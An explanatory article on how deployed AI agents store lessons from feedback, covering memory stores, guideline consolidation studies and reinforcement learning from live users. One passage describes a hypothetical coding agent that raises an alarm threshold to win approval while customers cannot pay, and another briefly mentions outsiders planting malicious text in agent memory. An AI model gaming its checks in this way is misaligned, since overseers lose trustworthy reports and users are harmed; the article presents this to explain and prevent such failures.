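# How deployed AI agents learn from feedback, and how wrong learning is prevented

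## What a deployed agent is and where it can store what it learns

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It takes an action, such as editing a file or querying a database, sees the result and acts again until it finishes the task or reaches a limit. A language model is a program that continues text, and its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set by training. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and do office work, often on the same code or for the same people for months. In that time an agent receives a lot of feedback, which is information about how its actions turned out, such as a failed test or a user's complaint. Learning from that feedback can keep the agent from repeating a mistake, but it can also preserve a false conclusion that would otherwise have been lost when the task ended, so that it affects later tasks.

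Deployment is the release of a model or agent for real use. Developers train the model, test it and train it again before deployment, but its weights normally stay fixed afterwards. One reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a neural network on new material can overwrite what it learned earlier. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) recounts research from 1989 that showed this. Every update also needs training infrastructure and a new round of evaluation and safety checks, as Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) note in *Learning on the Job*. Letta, a company that makes memory software for agents, warns that a model learning from millions of users may leak details of one person's work to another.

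Tablan and colleagues also work for a memory company, so both firms stand to gain if customers find retraining impractical. But *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026), a study of both methods by researchers at Apple and UC San Diego, also describes weight updates as costly and liable to harm performance on other tasks. A few products do retrain on the reactions of live users, but most deployed agents do not, so anything they learn has to be stored outside the model's weights.

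### The harness and the session

The harness is the software around the model: its instructions, tools, memory and control logic. Cloudflare, which sells hosting for agents, similarly lists model calls, prompt construction, tool selection and memory strategy. In *Continual learning for AI agents*, Harrison Chase (2026) of the software company LangChain divides Anthropic's coding agent into three parts: Claude is the model, the program Claude Code is the harness, and a file named CLAUDE.md holds the user's own instructions.

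Chase places such files outside the harness, while *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts memory and skills as parts of it. The disagreement is only about labels, but it can mislead readers, because an improvement "in the harness" may be new program code in one work and a new line in a notes file in the other.

An agent works in sessions. In Anthropic's hosted agents, each session starts by default without the state built up in earlier ones (Anthropic, *Using agent memory*). *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, points out that this reset confines most safety questions to a single task. The agent behaves well if its current instructions are clean and its current actions are authorised. Once notes survive from one session to the next, checking the current task is no longer enough, because a note saved months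 earlier may be the cause of what the agent does today.

### Three places to keep a lesson

A lesson is something an agent keeps from past experience that changes its later behaviour. Mirtaheri and colleagues write the model's behaviour as π_θ(· | c), the probabilities of its possible next outputs given the weights θ and the context c. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) defines context as the set of tokens (words and fragments of words) that the model receives when it produces its output. Experience can therefore affect the model only through c or θ.

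*Continual Learning Exam* adds a symbol, s, for state that persists in the harness, and defines continual learning in agents as using feedback and records of past interaction to update s, θ or both. Text in s, such as a saved note, has no effect on the model until something copies it into c.

That leaves three places where an agent can store a lesson. They differ in who can inspect the lesson, how many people it affects and what it takes to remove it.

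| Place | Who can read it | How far it spreads | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current context | The agent, and anyone with access to the session's log | One session | End the session |
| Memory store or skill file | Every person or agent with permission | One user, one organisation or all connected agents, depending on permissions | Edit it, delete it or restore an earlier version |
| Weights | Nobody directly; tests can reveal some effects | Everyone who uses the updated model | Restore older weights or train again |

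The current context holds the agent's instructions, the conversation, the results of its tools and any notes it has opened. An agent that discovers an odd file name can use it later in the same session without any training. Letta puts the context limit of leading models at 200,000 to 1 million tokens, and says reasoning can degrade well before that limit. When space runs short, a harness may replace older turns with a summary. This is called compaction, and it keeps a long job going but loses detail. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) uses "agent memory" only for knowledge from experience that carries over between sessions, according to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese press account of the article. Anthropic's article excludes compaction, learning within one conversation and changes to weights.

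A memory store is text kept outside the model and read back in later sessions. Anthropic's version is a collection of documents that appears to the agent as a folder. The agent reads and writes these documents with the same tools it uses for other files, and a note added automatically to its standing instructions gives the folder's location. A skill file is similar, but it contains a reusable procedure for one kind of task, such as publishing a new version of a particular website.

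Stored text can enter the context in two ways. The harness can load it at the start of a session, or the agent can search for it when it seems relevant. Claude Code does both, as 机器之心 describes. It loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, which shows where to find the rest. The agent always sees a loaded note, though it may not follow it, and a wrong note near the top of the index reaches every session. A note that the agent has to search for reaches fewer sessions, so it does less harm if it is wrong but also helps less if it is right.

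Whoever sets up a memory store chooses how widely it is shared. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of one store that a whole organisation can read but not change, alongside separate stores for each user that allow both reading and writing. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documents another product, which lets the developer decide where and how to keep the data. Tablan and colleagues built a much more open store, in which what one agent writes becomes available to every agent connected to the same memory, across sessions, users and even different models. Agents then need to learn a good lesson only once, but a bad lesson drawn from a single customer's unusual case can also spread to all of them.

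Lessons stored as text are also the easiest to correct. An engineer can read the text, compare two versions and restore the older one, and Anthropic's hosted stores log which agent and session each memory came from. But Ding and colleagues note that deleting a record often leaves behind summaries the agent made from it, and doesn't undo actions the agent has already taken.

Training spreads a lesson across many numbers in a model's weights, so there is no single line to read. Ding and colleagues write that "Parametric memory has no tombstone", meaning there is no way to mark one fact as deleted. A developer who has kept the old weights can go back to them, but the model then loses everything else it has learned since. Adapters reduce this problem. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged, and they can discard it separately.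 Each user could in principle have one, but Chase reports that developers mostly train for an agent as a whole. A lesson stored in weights takes up no context and needs no search because it is part of how the model responds, which also makes a mistake there hard to find.

### The feedback loop

Suppose a company uses a coding agent to maintain its online shop, and an engineer asks it to rename a column in the customer database. The agent edits the code and runs the tests, which pass. It then puts the change live, which programmers also call a deployment. It renames the column before replacing the shop's program, so for four minutes the old program looks for a column that no longer exists, and customers cannot pay.

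A verdict is a judgement, right or wrong, that an attempt succeeded or failed. This attempt receives several. The tests had already passed, but that verdict was wrong because they never ran the old program against the new database. After two minutes, errors cross a threshold and a monitoring program reports a failure. The next morning the engineer explains that the attempt failed because the column has to exist under both names until the new program runs on every server.

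The engineer's message includes the right answer as well as a verdict. Tablan and colleagues call this kind of feedback a correction, because it supplies the right answer after the work is done. From the alarm alone, the agent knows only that something went wrong among perhaps forty actions. It can reasonably record what to avoid, but it doesn't yet have grounds for a rule about what to do.

The agent may well have repaired the shop within those four minutes by restoring the old column name, but that repair is not yet lasting learning. *Self-improving agents*, which Kargwal wrote for the monitoring company Arize, counts learning as lasting only if future runs inherit it, whereas a retry or reflection helps only the current run. A lesson reaches future runs only if it is written to the agent's store, for example as "When a release renames a database column, keep both names until the new program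 runs on every server." The agent can write this during the work, or a separate job can extract it later from the records of many sessions.

Six weeks later, a different engineer asks for a similar change in a new session. The agent searches the store, which brings the note into its context, and the release goes through without an error. This success is feedback too. In the system that Tablan and colleagues built, agents report whether a retrieved note was useful, and those reports affect how prominently the note appears next time.

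How quickly the agent learns depends on two delays. The first is between an action and the feedback on it. Feedback takes seconds from a test, minutes from an alarm, and a day from the engineer. A billing error might not surface until the end of the month, after hundreds of other changes that could have caused it. The second delay is between receiving feedback and using it. The agent can use a note in its next session, while new weights must first be trained and tested.

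The quality of feedback depends on whether its verdict is correct and detailed enough to identify the cause. The passing tests, for example, gave an incorrect verdict. The source of feedback can be a test, an alarm, an engineer, a customer, another model or the agent itself. Each covers a different part of the outcome. People also have their own aims, so an engineer at the end of a long shift may approve anything that stops the alarm.

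Lessons affect the agent's later actions, and therefore the feedback it gets. If the agent had written "never rename a column" and obeyed it, no later release would have tested the rule, so the store would have held no evidence against it.

### Four kinds of wrong lesson

A wrong lesson is a stored change that makes an agent's later work worse than it would have been without the change, in the situations where the agent applies it. Even an accurate statement can be a wrong lesson if it has this effect. Work is worse when it serves the interests of the people it is for less well, which the score or approval the agent receives may not reflect.

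Some lessons are false from the start. For example, the log of the failed release might also contain a harmless warning about low memory, and the agent might write that the server ran out of memory and needs enlarging before every release. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, add that false lessons can also come from statements the model made up and from malicious text that an outsider planted for the agent to read. They explain that an error affects one lookup when an agent uses a fixed library, but persists and leads to further errors in a store that the agent keeps rewriting. Comparing notes with the original record can expose many of the false ones, if someone has kept the record.

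A lesson can also be true but applied too widely. The rule about two column names is sound for a live database that many servers share. Suppose a later job shortens the notes, and the rule becomes "never remove a column during a release". If the company then has to delete a column of card numbers immediately, the agent leaves it in place. Lam and colleagues call the distortion of stored facts through repeated summarising "semantic drift", and losing a rule's condition is an especially damaging form of it. A lesson can also be applied too widely without being rewritten. Ding and colleagues describe an agent that learns a skill from one success and replays it in a situation where it does not fit. A reviewer can ask where a written rule should apply, but a lesson in the weights has no written condition, so only tests can show how far it extends.

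Other lessons were once correct but have become false because the world changed, which is called concept drift. For example, the shop might move to a release system that pauses all traffic while it replaces the program. The two-name procedure would then only create a second copy of customer data, which can stop matching the first. No check at the time of writing could have caught this, because the note was correct then, and nothing in its text marks it as expired. Ding and colleagues warn that a summary from months ago can override fresh evidence just because it matches the agent's search more strongly.

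The hardest kind of bad lesson to notice is one that earns approval but causes harm. Suppose the engineer approves every release that sets off no alarm, and the agent finds that raising the alarm's threshold beforehand leads to approval. The lesson is correct about approval, but customers still cannot pay. If the engineer's verdict also feeds a reward, the number that reinforcement training tries to raise, this is reward hacking, because the number goes up without the result it was meant to measure. Kargwal offers a practical rule that a system under evaluation should not be able to rewrite the test that certifies it. A false, overextended or outdated lesson will often cause a visible failure eventually, which produces some feedback against it. Here the feedback supports the lesson every time the agent uses it, so the evidence against it has to come from a different source than the agent's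 verdicts, such as the shop's daily takings.

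## How agents turn past work into written lessons

The record of a single task can run to twenty or more steps of code, output and error messages, and little of it helps with the next task. Developers therefore build a pipeline that reduces these records to short notes. The harness records the attempt, a model extracts lessons from the record, a consolidation step merges overlapping lessons, and the harness gives the agent some or all of the lessons when a new task starts.

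IBM's open-source library altk-evolve is a good case to follow because its developers published their failures along with their scores. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian et al., 2026) describes how they tested it with six models and built it into two IBM products, CUGA (an assistant made of several cooperating agents) and watsonx Orchestrate (a platform on which companies build their own assistants). Before designing the library, the developers read hundreds of records of agents at work and found that the agents rarely lacked knowledge. For example, agents knew how to request a list but read only part of it, or knew the user had contacts but picked the wrong one. Such mistakes recur, so an agent's own history should contain the material to correct them.

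### From a record to a guideline

Researchers call the full record of an attempt a trajectory. IBM's altk-evolve can capture trajectories from the software that calls the model, copy them from a monitoring system, or receive them from the agent when it finishes. A language model then reads each trajectory and writes one to three short instructions about what to do differently next time. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026), an earlier work by the same group, also splits a trajectory into phases such as logging in and fetching data. A tip about logging in can then help with an otherwise unrelated task.

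An assistant in watsonx Orchestrate tried to submit an expense claim with a receipt in the HEIC image format, had to convert the file, and submitted the claim a second time. The lesson was to convert receipts in unsupported formats before submitting a claim. When another employee later sent a TIFF file, the assistant converted it first and submitted the claim once. This is a single example, but the lesson was useful because a duplicate submission can lead to a duplicate payment.

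Each lesson also has a label showing whether it came from a success or a failure. In the IBM experiments, the benchmark's checks determined this label, not the agent's opinion of its work, so the results provide little evidence about learning from wrong labels. The model that did the work also wrote and merged the lessons, without a stronger model to teach it or human labels. From 147 trajectories, DeepSeek-V3.2 produced 290 lessons, 228 from successes and 62 from failures.

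Many of these lessons repeat each other. If the agent learns in five separate tasks how to read a list in several parts, it will write that down five times, and a later search for the most relevant notes may return all five. To consolidate lessons, altk-evolve first groups similar ones by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. A model then merges lessons within a group, but only if following one amounts to following the other.

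Each resulting guideline has a support count, which is the number of lessons merged into it. The software requires these counts to add up to the number of lessons the agent began with, and it keeps any lesson the model overlooks unchanged. DeepSeek's 290 lessons became 191 guidelines, of which 144 had a support count of one and the other 47 combined the remaining 146 lessons. Although this rule keeps every lesson in the count, a model can still word a merged guideline badly.

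The harness can put every guideline into the agent's context or only some. When it selects, it always includes a core of guidelines with a support of at least three, adds those whose original task most resembles the current one, and leaves the rest in the store.

This kind of selection needs provenance, a record of where each lesson came from and what supports it. IBM corrupted that record twice without noticing at first. One version of the consolidation step rebuilt each guideline from a fixed list of fields and dropped everything else, including the support count. Another counted a lesson twice whenever the model listed it twice in one merge. The developers now run an automatic test that compares total support before and after consolidation. In CUGA, one part of the code never wrote to memory, so the store kept its initial contents and an evaluation on 50 tasks found no significant effect.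 Because no error message appeared, IBM now recommends checking that the store grows.

### How many guidelines help

IBM's main test was AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday applications, including email, payments and music, with about a hundred invented users. The agent writes and runs code to carry out each request. Jayaram and colleagues drew all lessons from AppWorld's training and development tasks, then tested the agent on 168 other tasks. Task completion is the percentage of tasks on which the agent's work passes every check.

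| Model | No memory | All guidelines (number) | Best setting tried (number) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 95.2 (207) | 95.2 (207) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.5 | Not run | 94.6 (12) |
| GLM-5 | 87.5 | 87.5 (72) | 87.5 (72) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 89.3 (191) | 89.3 (191) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 63.4 | 64.6 (87) | 64.6 (87) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9 | 51.2 (199) | 55.4 (about 29) |

Small differences in this table mean little. Two runs of gpt-oss-120b with identical settings scored 56.0 and 54.8. When IBM repeated a DeepSeek configuration, about 32 of the 168 tasks switched between pass and fail, though the total barely changed. The developers had already fixed the random seed and set the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. They now treat any difference below about five tasks, or three percentage points, as noise. By that standard, GLM-5 and Gemma showed no measurable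 gain, GPT-5.5's gain is borderline, and the gains for DeepSeek, gpt-oss and Opus are probably real.

DeepSeek also improved on a stricter measure. AppWorld groups variants of the same request into scenarios, and a scenario counts only if the agent completes every variant. DeepSeek's scenario score rose from 64.3 to 80.4, mostly because of medium-difficulty tasks, where the share of completed scenarios rose from 62.5% to 93.8%. For gpt-oss, the share on the hardest tasks rose only from 4.8% to 9.5%. Guidelines seem to help most when the agent is already close to succeeding.

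The developers had first asked the model for a small set of highly relevant rules. It wrote twelve that read well, but they raised DeepSeek's score by only 2.9 points, against 9.5 for the full 191. Jayaram and colleagues attribute the difference to the 144 guidelines that came from a single lesson each, which a summariser tends to discard because each occurred only once. Their intermediate results suggest a smaller role for those 144. DeepSeek scored 85.7 with only the 47 guidelines drawn from two or more lessons, and adding the other 144 raised that by 3.6 points, or about six tasks. The rest of the gap may come from detail lost in the twelve rules. Short lists can still help, as Opus gained 4.1 points from a twelve-rule summary.

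gpt-oss-120b did best with a selection of about 29 guidelines per task. IBM concludes that the right amount of memory depends on the model, and that a weaker model can drown in advice that helps a stronger one. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The gap between the selection and the full set is seven tasks, the full set had only one run, and IBM picked the best setting by looking at scores on the test tasks. Each model also wrote its own guidelines, so gpt-oss may have done better with fewer because many of its guidelines were poor. Giving it DeepSeek's guidelines would help to separate these explanations.

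A repeat test in CUGA more strongly supports keeping the long list, at least for strong models. After the memory bug was fixed, GLM-5.3-Flash completed 87.8% of tasks without memory, 88.4% with 29 high-support guidelines and 93.2% with all 164. These are averages of two runs, and both runs with the full set beat both runs without memory. The full set used 36% more tokens per task. GPT-4.1 improved by only 1.4 points in the same product, or about two tasks, which is within the noise.

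### A popular rule that was wrong

Applications often return a long list in pages, and an agent has to keep requesting pages until it has them all. Many of DeepSeek's attempts led to the same guideline, "loop until fewer than the page limit are returned," on the theory that a page that isn't full must be the last one.

The rule works if the agent knows how many items fit on a page. The agent stops as soon as a page holds fewer items than it assumes a full page holds. If the assumed number is correct or too low, a full page never triggers the stop. If it is too high, the agent stops after the first page, however long the list is.

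In the task that failed, the application returned 5 items a page by default, but the agent assumed 20. The agent stopped at the first page that seemed partly empty, which works when it knows the page size. If the list had 23 items, for example, it would receive 5, take the first page to be the last and miss the other 18. Its code ran without an error and every item it had collected was genuine, so nothing in the session showed that the list was incomplete. The agent had passed this task before it had any memory.

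An IBM developer rewrote the guideline by hand as "pass an explicit page limit and loop until a page comes back empty." An empty page marks the end for any page size, though checking for it takes one extra request. The agent then passed the task again. Its score on the hardest tasks also rose from 66.7 to 73.0, but the difference is only about four tasks and could be chance.

The guideline's high support did not reveal its hidden assumption, because support counts how often the agent reached a conclusion, not whether anyone tested it. An attempt in which the agent happened to know the page limit would add to the count without testing the assumption. The attempts also weren't independent evidence, since the same model wrote every lesson and could repeat the same oversight each time. High support makes such an error spread further, because altk-evolve sends the best-supported guidelines to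 every task.

altk-evolve has no way to register that a guideline has been contradicted, has gone out of date or does harm. Some other systems do. In ExpeL, an earlier research system, a model can vote a lesson down until the system deletes it, and Anthropic's offline review of notes removes stale entries. Jayaram and colleagues call a signal of correctness or recency the most important missing part of their design, and say they would not leave a memory loop unattended without one.

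### Separate roles for acting, reflecting and editing

*Agentic Context Engineering*, or ACE (Qizheng Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), gives a language model three roles. The Generator attempts the task. The Reflector reads the attempt and explains what went wrong or right, and can revise its explanation several times. The Curator compares that explanation with the existing notes, called a playbook, and proposes entries only for what is missing. An ordinary program then adds the new entries, so no model rewrites the whole playbook.

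Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often it helped and how often it misled. The Generator can point out which entries it used, and the Reflector labels them helpful, harmful or neutral. This gives ACE some of the evidence that altk-evolve lacks, although the accuracy of a label depends on how well the Reflector understands the failure. A later clean-up removes near-duplicates by comparing embeddings.

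The Reflector's instructions for AppWorld include a worked example in which an agent reads a fixed number of pages and finds only 10 of a user's 23 playlists. The lesson is to keep reading pages until the application returns no more results, which avoids the mistaken assumption that IBM's agent made. Qizheng Zhang and colleagues wrote this example themselves, and it gives the Reflector a correct solution for comparison, so it does not show that a Reflector would find the safer rule on its own.

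On AppWorld, ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average across four completion scores from 42.4 to 59.4 when the Reflector could see correct solutions during learning, and to 57.2 when it relied instead on signals such as whether the code ran. Without the separate Reflector and repeated passes over the training tasks, ACE still scored 55.1. Most of the gain therefore came from building a detailed playbook, and the Reflector and repeated passes added a smaller amount.

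ACE's strongest evidence supports updating an agent's notes piece by piece instead of rewriting them in full. Qizheng Zhang and colleagues observed another system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which a model rewrites all its notes after each task. At step 60 the notes held 18,282 tokens and the agent scored 66.7. One step later the model had cut them to 122 tokens, and the score fell to 57.1, below the 63.7 the agent scored without notes. They call this context collapse. It is one case, but they also tested ACE itself with both methods. On AppWorld's normal test tasks, the completion score was 67.3 with full rewriting and 76.2 with piecemeal updates, both up from 63.7 without notes.

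The playbook still helped when some of the advice was bad. In a test on labelling financial documents, Qizheng Zhang and colleagues told the Reflector to produce harmful advice at regular intervals. Harmful advice at every fifth step cut accuracy from 78.3 to 76.1, above the 70.7 of a model without a playbook. When the advice was harmful at every step, accuracy fell to 66.7. Advice that is wrong in the same way each time, like IBM's page rule, may be more dangerous than occasional sabotage, but this test didn't measure its effect.

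When IBM ran ACE on its own computers with DeepSeek-V3.2, ACE raised the model's score from 72.0 to 80.4, and altk-evolve raised it from 79.8 to 89.3. The starting scores differed because ACE came with a different harness from IBM's. IBM first thought, from the final scores, that altk-evolve had won easily, but the difference between the gains, 8.4 and 9.5 points, is well within the noise. Token use differed more clearly, at 634,000 per task for ACE and 263,000 for altk-evolve. The difference in price is proportionally smaller, because providers charge less for text they have recently processed. In a test with GPT-5.1, Qizheng Zhang and colleagues found that this discount cut the cost of ACE's input by 82.6%.

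### How consolidation spoils good evidence

Both systems try to limit how much a model rewrites. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Dylan Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when a model rewrites its lessons repeatedly. The researchers chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The puzzles were in the style of ARC-AGI, a test in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. They gave the model the correct solutions one at a time and had it update its written lessons after each. Its accuracy on those puzzles fell from 100% to about 54%.

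The detailed results show that GPT-5.4 still solved 54% of the puzzles and failed about 46%. The abstract mistakenly says that it "fails on 54%", and *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, Zhang's shorter account of the study, repeats the error.

Even the 46% figure probably exaggerates the damage. When researchers choose puzzles because a model has solved them, some of those successes were lucky, and the model would miss a few on another try even without memory. A larger test of 33 puzzles, repeated ten times, is a fairer measure. GPT-5.4 solved an average of 58.5% per attempt without memory, 55.1% after one round of consolidation and 38.5% after ten. After the tenth round, it failed 13 of the 33 puzzles on all ten attempts, although it had solved each of those 13 at least once without memory.

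The solutions were all correct, so the harm must have come from what the model did with them. In one run, the model solved 18 puzzles when it wrote lessons from all 19 solutions at once, and 10 when it updated the lessons after each puzzle. Over ten runs, it averaged 70.0% with the single pass and 55.8% with the repeated updates. A single pass is therefore safer than a long series of updates, though it also loses something.

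Zhang traces how a lesson about recolouring the largest object in a grid degraded. In the first version, the property to compare was size. After fifty rounds, the lesson was to find whichever object had the highest value of some unspecified numerical property, which could no longer help anyone solve the puzzle. Another lesson combined steps from different kinds of puzzle into a procedure that solved none of them. In a simulated science laboratory, an agent wrote that changing the state of a substance may require a lighter, fire or an oven. The advice had lost the condition that it applies only to heating, and many of those tasks require cooling.

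In a simulated shop, removing one stored procedure raised the agent's success rate. The procedure had led the agent to keep clicking to the next page when it should have bought a product.

Zhang attributes the drift to how a model summarises. The model generates new text each time it rewrites a lesson, then treats that text as fact in the next rewrite. Unusual details are the most likely to disappear because they are the least predictable, leaving what sounds like a good general lesson. This explanation fits the examples, but the experiments do not test it directly.

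Dylan Zhang and colleagues looked for the harmful step by changing what the model could do during updates. They ran 400 updates, one puzzle at a time, and then tested GPT-5.4 on new puzzles of the same kinds.

| What the model could use or change | Accuracy on new puzzles |
|---|---|
| No memory | 38.6 |
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2 |
| Add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0 |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0 |
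| Add lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0 |
| Keep the solved puzzles, with no lessons | 76.6 |

The researchers call rewriting the most damaging single step. Their table suggests that seeing old lessons while writing new ones did at least as much harm, since banning edits alone raised accuracy from 43.2 to 50, while hiding the old lessons raised it from 50 to 70. When the model received eight puzzles per update, hiding the old lessons no longer helped, and the store filled with repetition until it no longer fitted in the context. Deleting lessons helped at both batch sizes. Waiting for more evidence also helped, with ordinary consolidation reaching 59.0 at 32 puzzles per update.

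Stronger models had the same problem. Dylan Zhang and colleagues gave four of them a general coding harness and full control over their own notes. Each improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% with it, and then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%. The test had only 50 puzzles, and measuring a decline from the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate it. Even so, three of the four models finished no better than they had scored without memory, and two of those, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, finished ten points worse.

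Keeping the solved puzzles gave the best result here, but this test favours that approach because the new puzzles belonged to the same six families as the old ones, so the agent could often adapt a correct program it could already see. Results on other benchmarks were more mixed. Dylan Zhang and colleagues compared logs of past attempts, each shortened but not merged with others, with lessons from ACE and two similar systems. The logs gave better results for all three models tested on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. GPT-5.4-mini scored 54 there without memory, 92 with its best selection of logs and 85 with its best set of lessons. On AppWorld, where IBM ran its tests, ACE beat every selection of logs for two of the four models.

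### Whether agents use what the lessons say

An agent's score can rise after a harness adds lessons even if the agent makes little use of their content. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* by damaging the stored experience in four memory systems, including ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet, and observing what changed. They removed the content of raw histories, shuffled the steps or substituted a history from an unrelated task. In condensed lessons, they corrupted key words, substituted irrelevant advice or replaced the text with meaningless symbols.

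Altering the histories usually made agents perform worse, while altering the condensed lessons mostly made little difference. When GPT-5.2 did household chores using histories gathered by a team of agents, shuffling the steps in those histories cut its success rate from 75.4% to 47.0%. In the same kind of test, Qwen3-235B succeeded 77.6% of the time when the lessons were replaced with symbols, compared with 78.4% with the real lessons.

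The agents might have preferred the histories only because they had both histories and condensed lessons. So Zhao and colleagues tested ReasoningBank, a system that supplies only condensed lessons, on simulated websites. Removing the lessons lowered success on all four groups of tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant advice or symbols often did not. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a block of text in the context, whatever its content. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the block's presence or format may have an effect, but they don't establish how.

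They offer three reasons why condensed lessons have so little influence. First, many lessons are vague. Second, the lessons scored consistently low on a method that estimates how much each part of the context affects the output, while the agent's current work had the most influence in the model's later layers. Third, models often know enough to answer factual questions without experience, so damaging the histories made little difference there either.

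Agents do sometimes follow condensed lessons, though. In one case from the same study, a user asked what refund to expect for a cancelled order. A stored lesson advised against opening an order's details if the total was already visible. The agent followed it and gave a wrong answer. Without the lesson, it opened the details and found the correct refund of $365.42.

IBM's page rule is a similar case, and stronger evidence that content can matter. The agent failed because it followed the guideline, and passed again after a developer reworded it. Content may matter here partly because of how IBM's guidelines are worded. A sample lesson in Zhao and colleagues' study is to refine a search that keeps returning unrelated results, which a capable model would probably do anyway. IBM's page rule specifies exactly when to stop requesting pages, and ACE prompts its Reflector to note details such as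 the form of data an application returns. A model is less likely to have this information already, so it has more reason to use it.

IBM also consolidated under favourable conditions. Before testing, it took a complete set of lessons, merged only the equivalent ones and left the rest unchanged. Dylan Zhang and colleagues found the most damage when a model updated its lessons hundreds of times. An agent in daily use is closer to their experiment than to IBM's because it keeps gaining new experience. IBM's results don't show how a year of merging would affect altk-evolve's guidelines.

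The results also don't show how much of the 9.5-point gain came from the content of the guidelines. IBM compared its guidelines with no memory, but not with raw histories or with 191 irrelevant guidelines of the same length. Testing the irrelevant set would be easy and would show how much of the gain comes from having extra text in the context. Until someone does, the results justify using specific guidelines on tasks like AppWorld's, but not deleting the trajectories behind them. If a guideline turns out to be wrong, the original trajectory is the only place to find the condition it left out.

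## How live use changes a model's weights

A developer can also use feedback from live users to change the model's weights, without adding notes to an agent's context. The developer releases a model, records how people respond to its work and turns those responses into rewards. A training program then adjusts the weights to make actions that earned high rewards more likely. If the new version passes tests, the developer releases it and repeats the process.

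Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has described two such systems. Tab suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and Composer is a model that works as a coding agent. Cursor does much of Composer's training in simulated coding sessions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that these simulations reproduce a computer well but the person using it badly. Training on real sessions removes the error that comes from simulating the person.

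### A reward for pressing a key

Tab came first and has the simpler reward. It handles over 400 million requests a day, and each unwanted suggestion distracts somebody. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion scores +0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

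0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model trained on this reward should show nothing when acceptance is less likely than that. Cursor trained this decision into the model's own weights. Parth Thakkar examined GitHub's rival product, Copilot, in 2022 and found that it instead used a separate filter to hide suggestions with a score below 15%.

Cursor reports that the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is relative to the old rate, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). In that case, nearly all the improvement came from interrupting them with fewer unwanted suggestions.

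Keypresses are a crude measure of whether a suggestion was useful. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's system that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user does not press Tab within ten seconds. If a programmer spends eleven seconds reading a long suggestion, the system records a rejection even if the programmer finds it useful.

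### The policy-gradient update

Both of Cursor's systems learn by reinforcement, and Tab's developers name their method as the policy gradient. A policy is a model's way of choosing actions, written π_θ(a | c) as before, with a for the action. The textbook by Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the update in essentially this form:

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇_θ log π_θ(a | c)

Here Δθ is the change to the weights, and ∝ means "is proportional to". ∇_θ log π_θ(a | c) is the direction in which to move the weights to make action a more likely in context c. Ψ is a score for how well the action turned out. A positive Ψ makes the action more likely in similar contexts, and a negative one makes it less likely. The developer chooses a learning rate, which scales the step.

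If programmers accept 30 of 100 similar suggestions from Tab, the acceptances add a total weight of 30 × 0.75 = 22.5 in favour of showing such suggestions, and the rejections add 70 × 0.25 = 17.5 against, so Tab shows them more often. If programmers accept only 20, the totals are 15 and 20, and Tab shows them less often. A single reaction therefore means little. Jackson and colleagues collect billions of tokens for each update to Composer and still describe the objective as noisy.

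In practice, Ψ is often the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline such as the average reward in the batch. Lambert shows that subtracting a baseline makes the updates less erratic without changing their average, provided the baseline does not depend on the action. Developers often compute the baseline from several attempts by the model at the same task. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes doing this in simulated sessions, but a live user normally sees only one attempt.

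The formula also requires that the recorded actions come from the model being trained. After one update, the model differs slightly from the one that produced the records. Proximal policy optimization, a common method, corrects for this by multiplying each record's contribution by π_new(a | c) / π_old(a | c), the action's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. It also limits the gain from moving that ratio outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Cursor reduces the problem by releasing each update quickly and collecting new reactions to it. For Tab, release and collection together took 1.5 to 2 hours per step.

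### The penalty for moving away from the old model

A model can learn so much from one reward that it gets worse at other things, which Lambert calls over-optimisation. A developer can discourage this by subtracting a penalty from the reward r:

total reward = r − β · D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

π_ref is a frozen copy of an earlier model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of log π_θ(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over the outputs y that the new model produces for requests x. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the new model favours outputs that the old one rarely produced.

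Suppose the old model used each of two ways of fixing a bug half the time, and the new one uses the first 80% of the time. The divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. With β at 0.1, the penalty is about 0.02 points of reward, so the change is worthwhile only if it raises the average reward by more than that.

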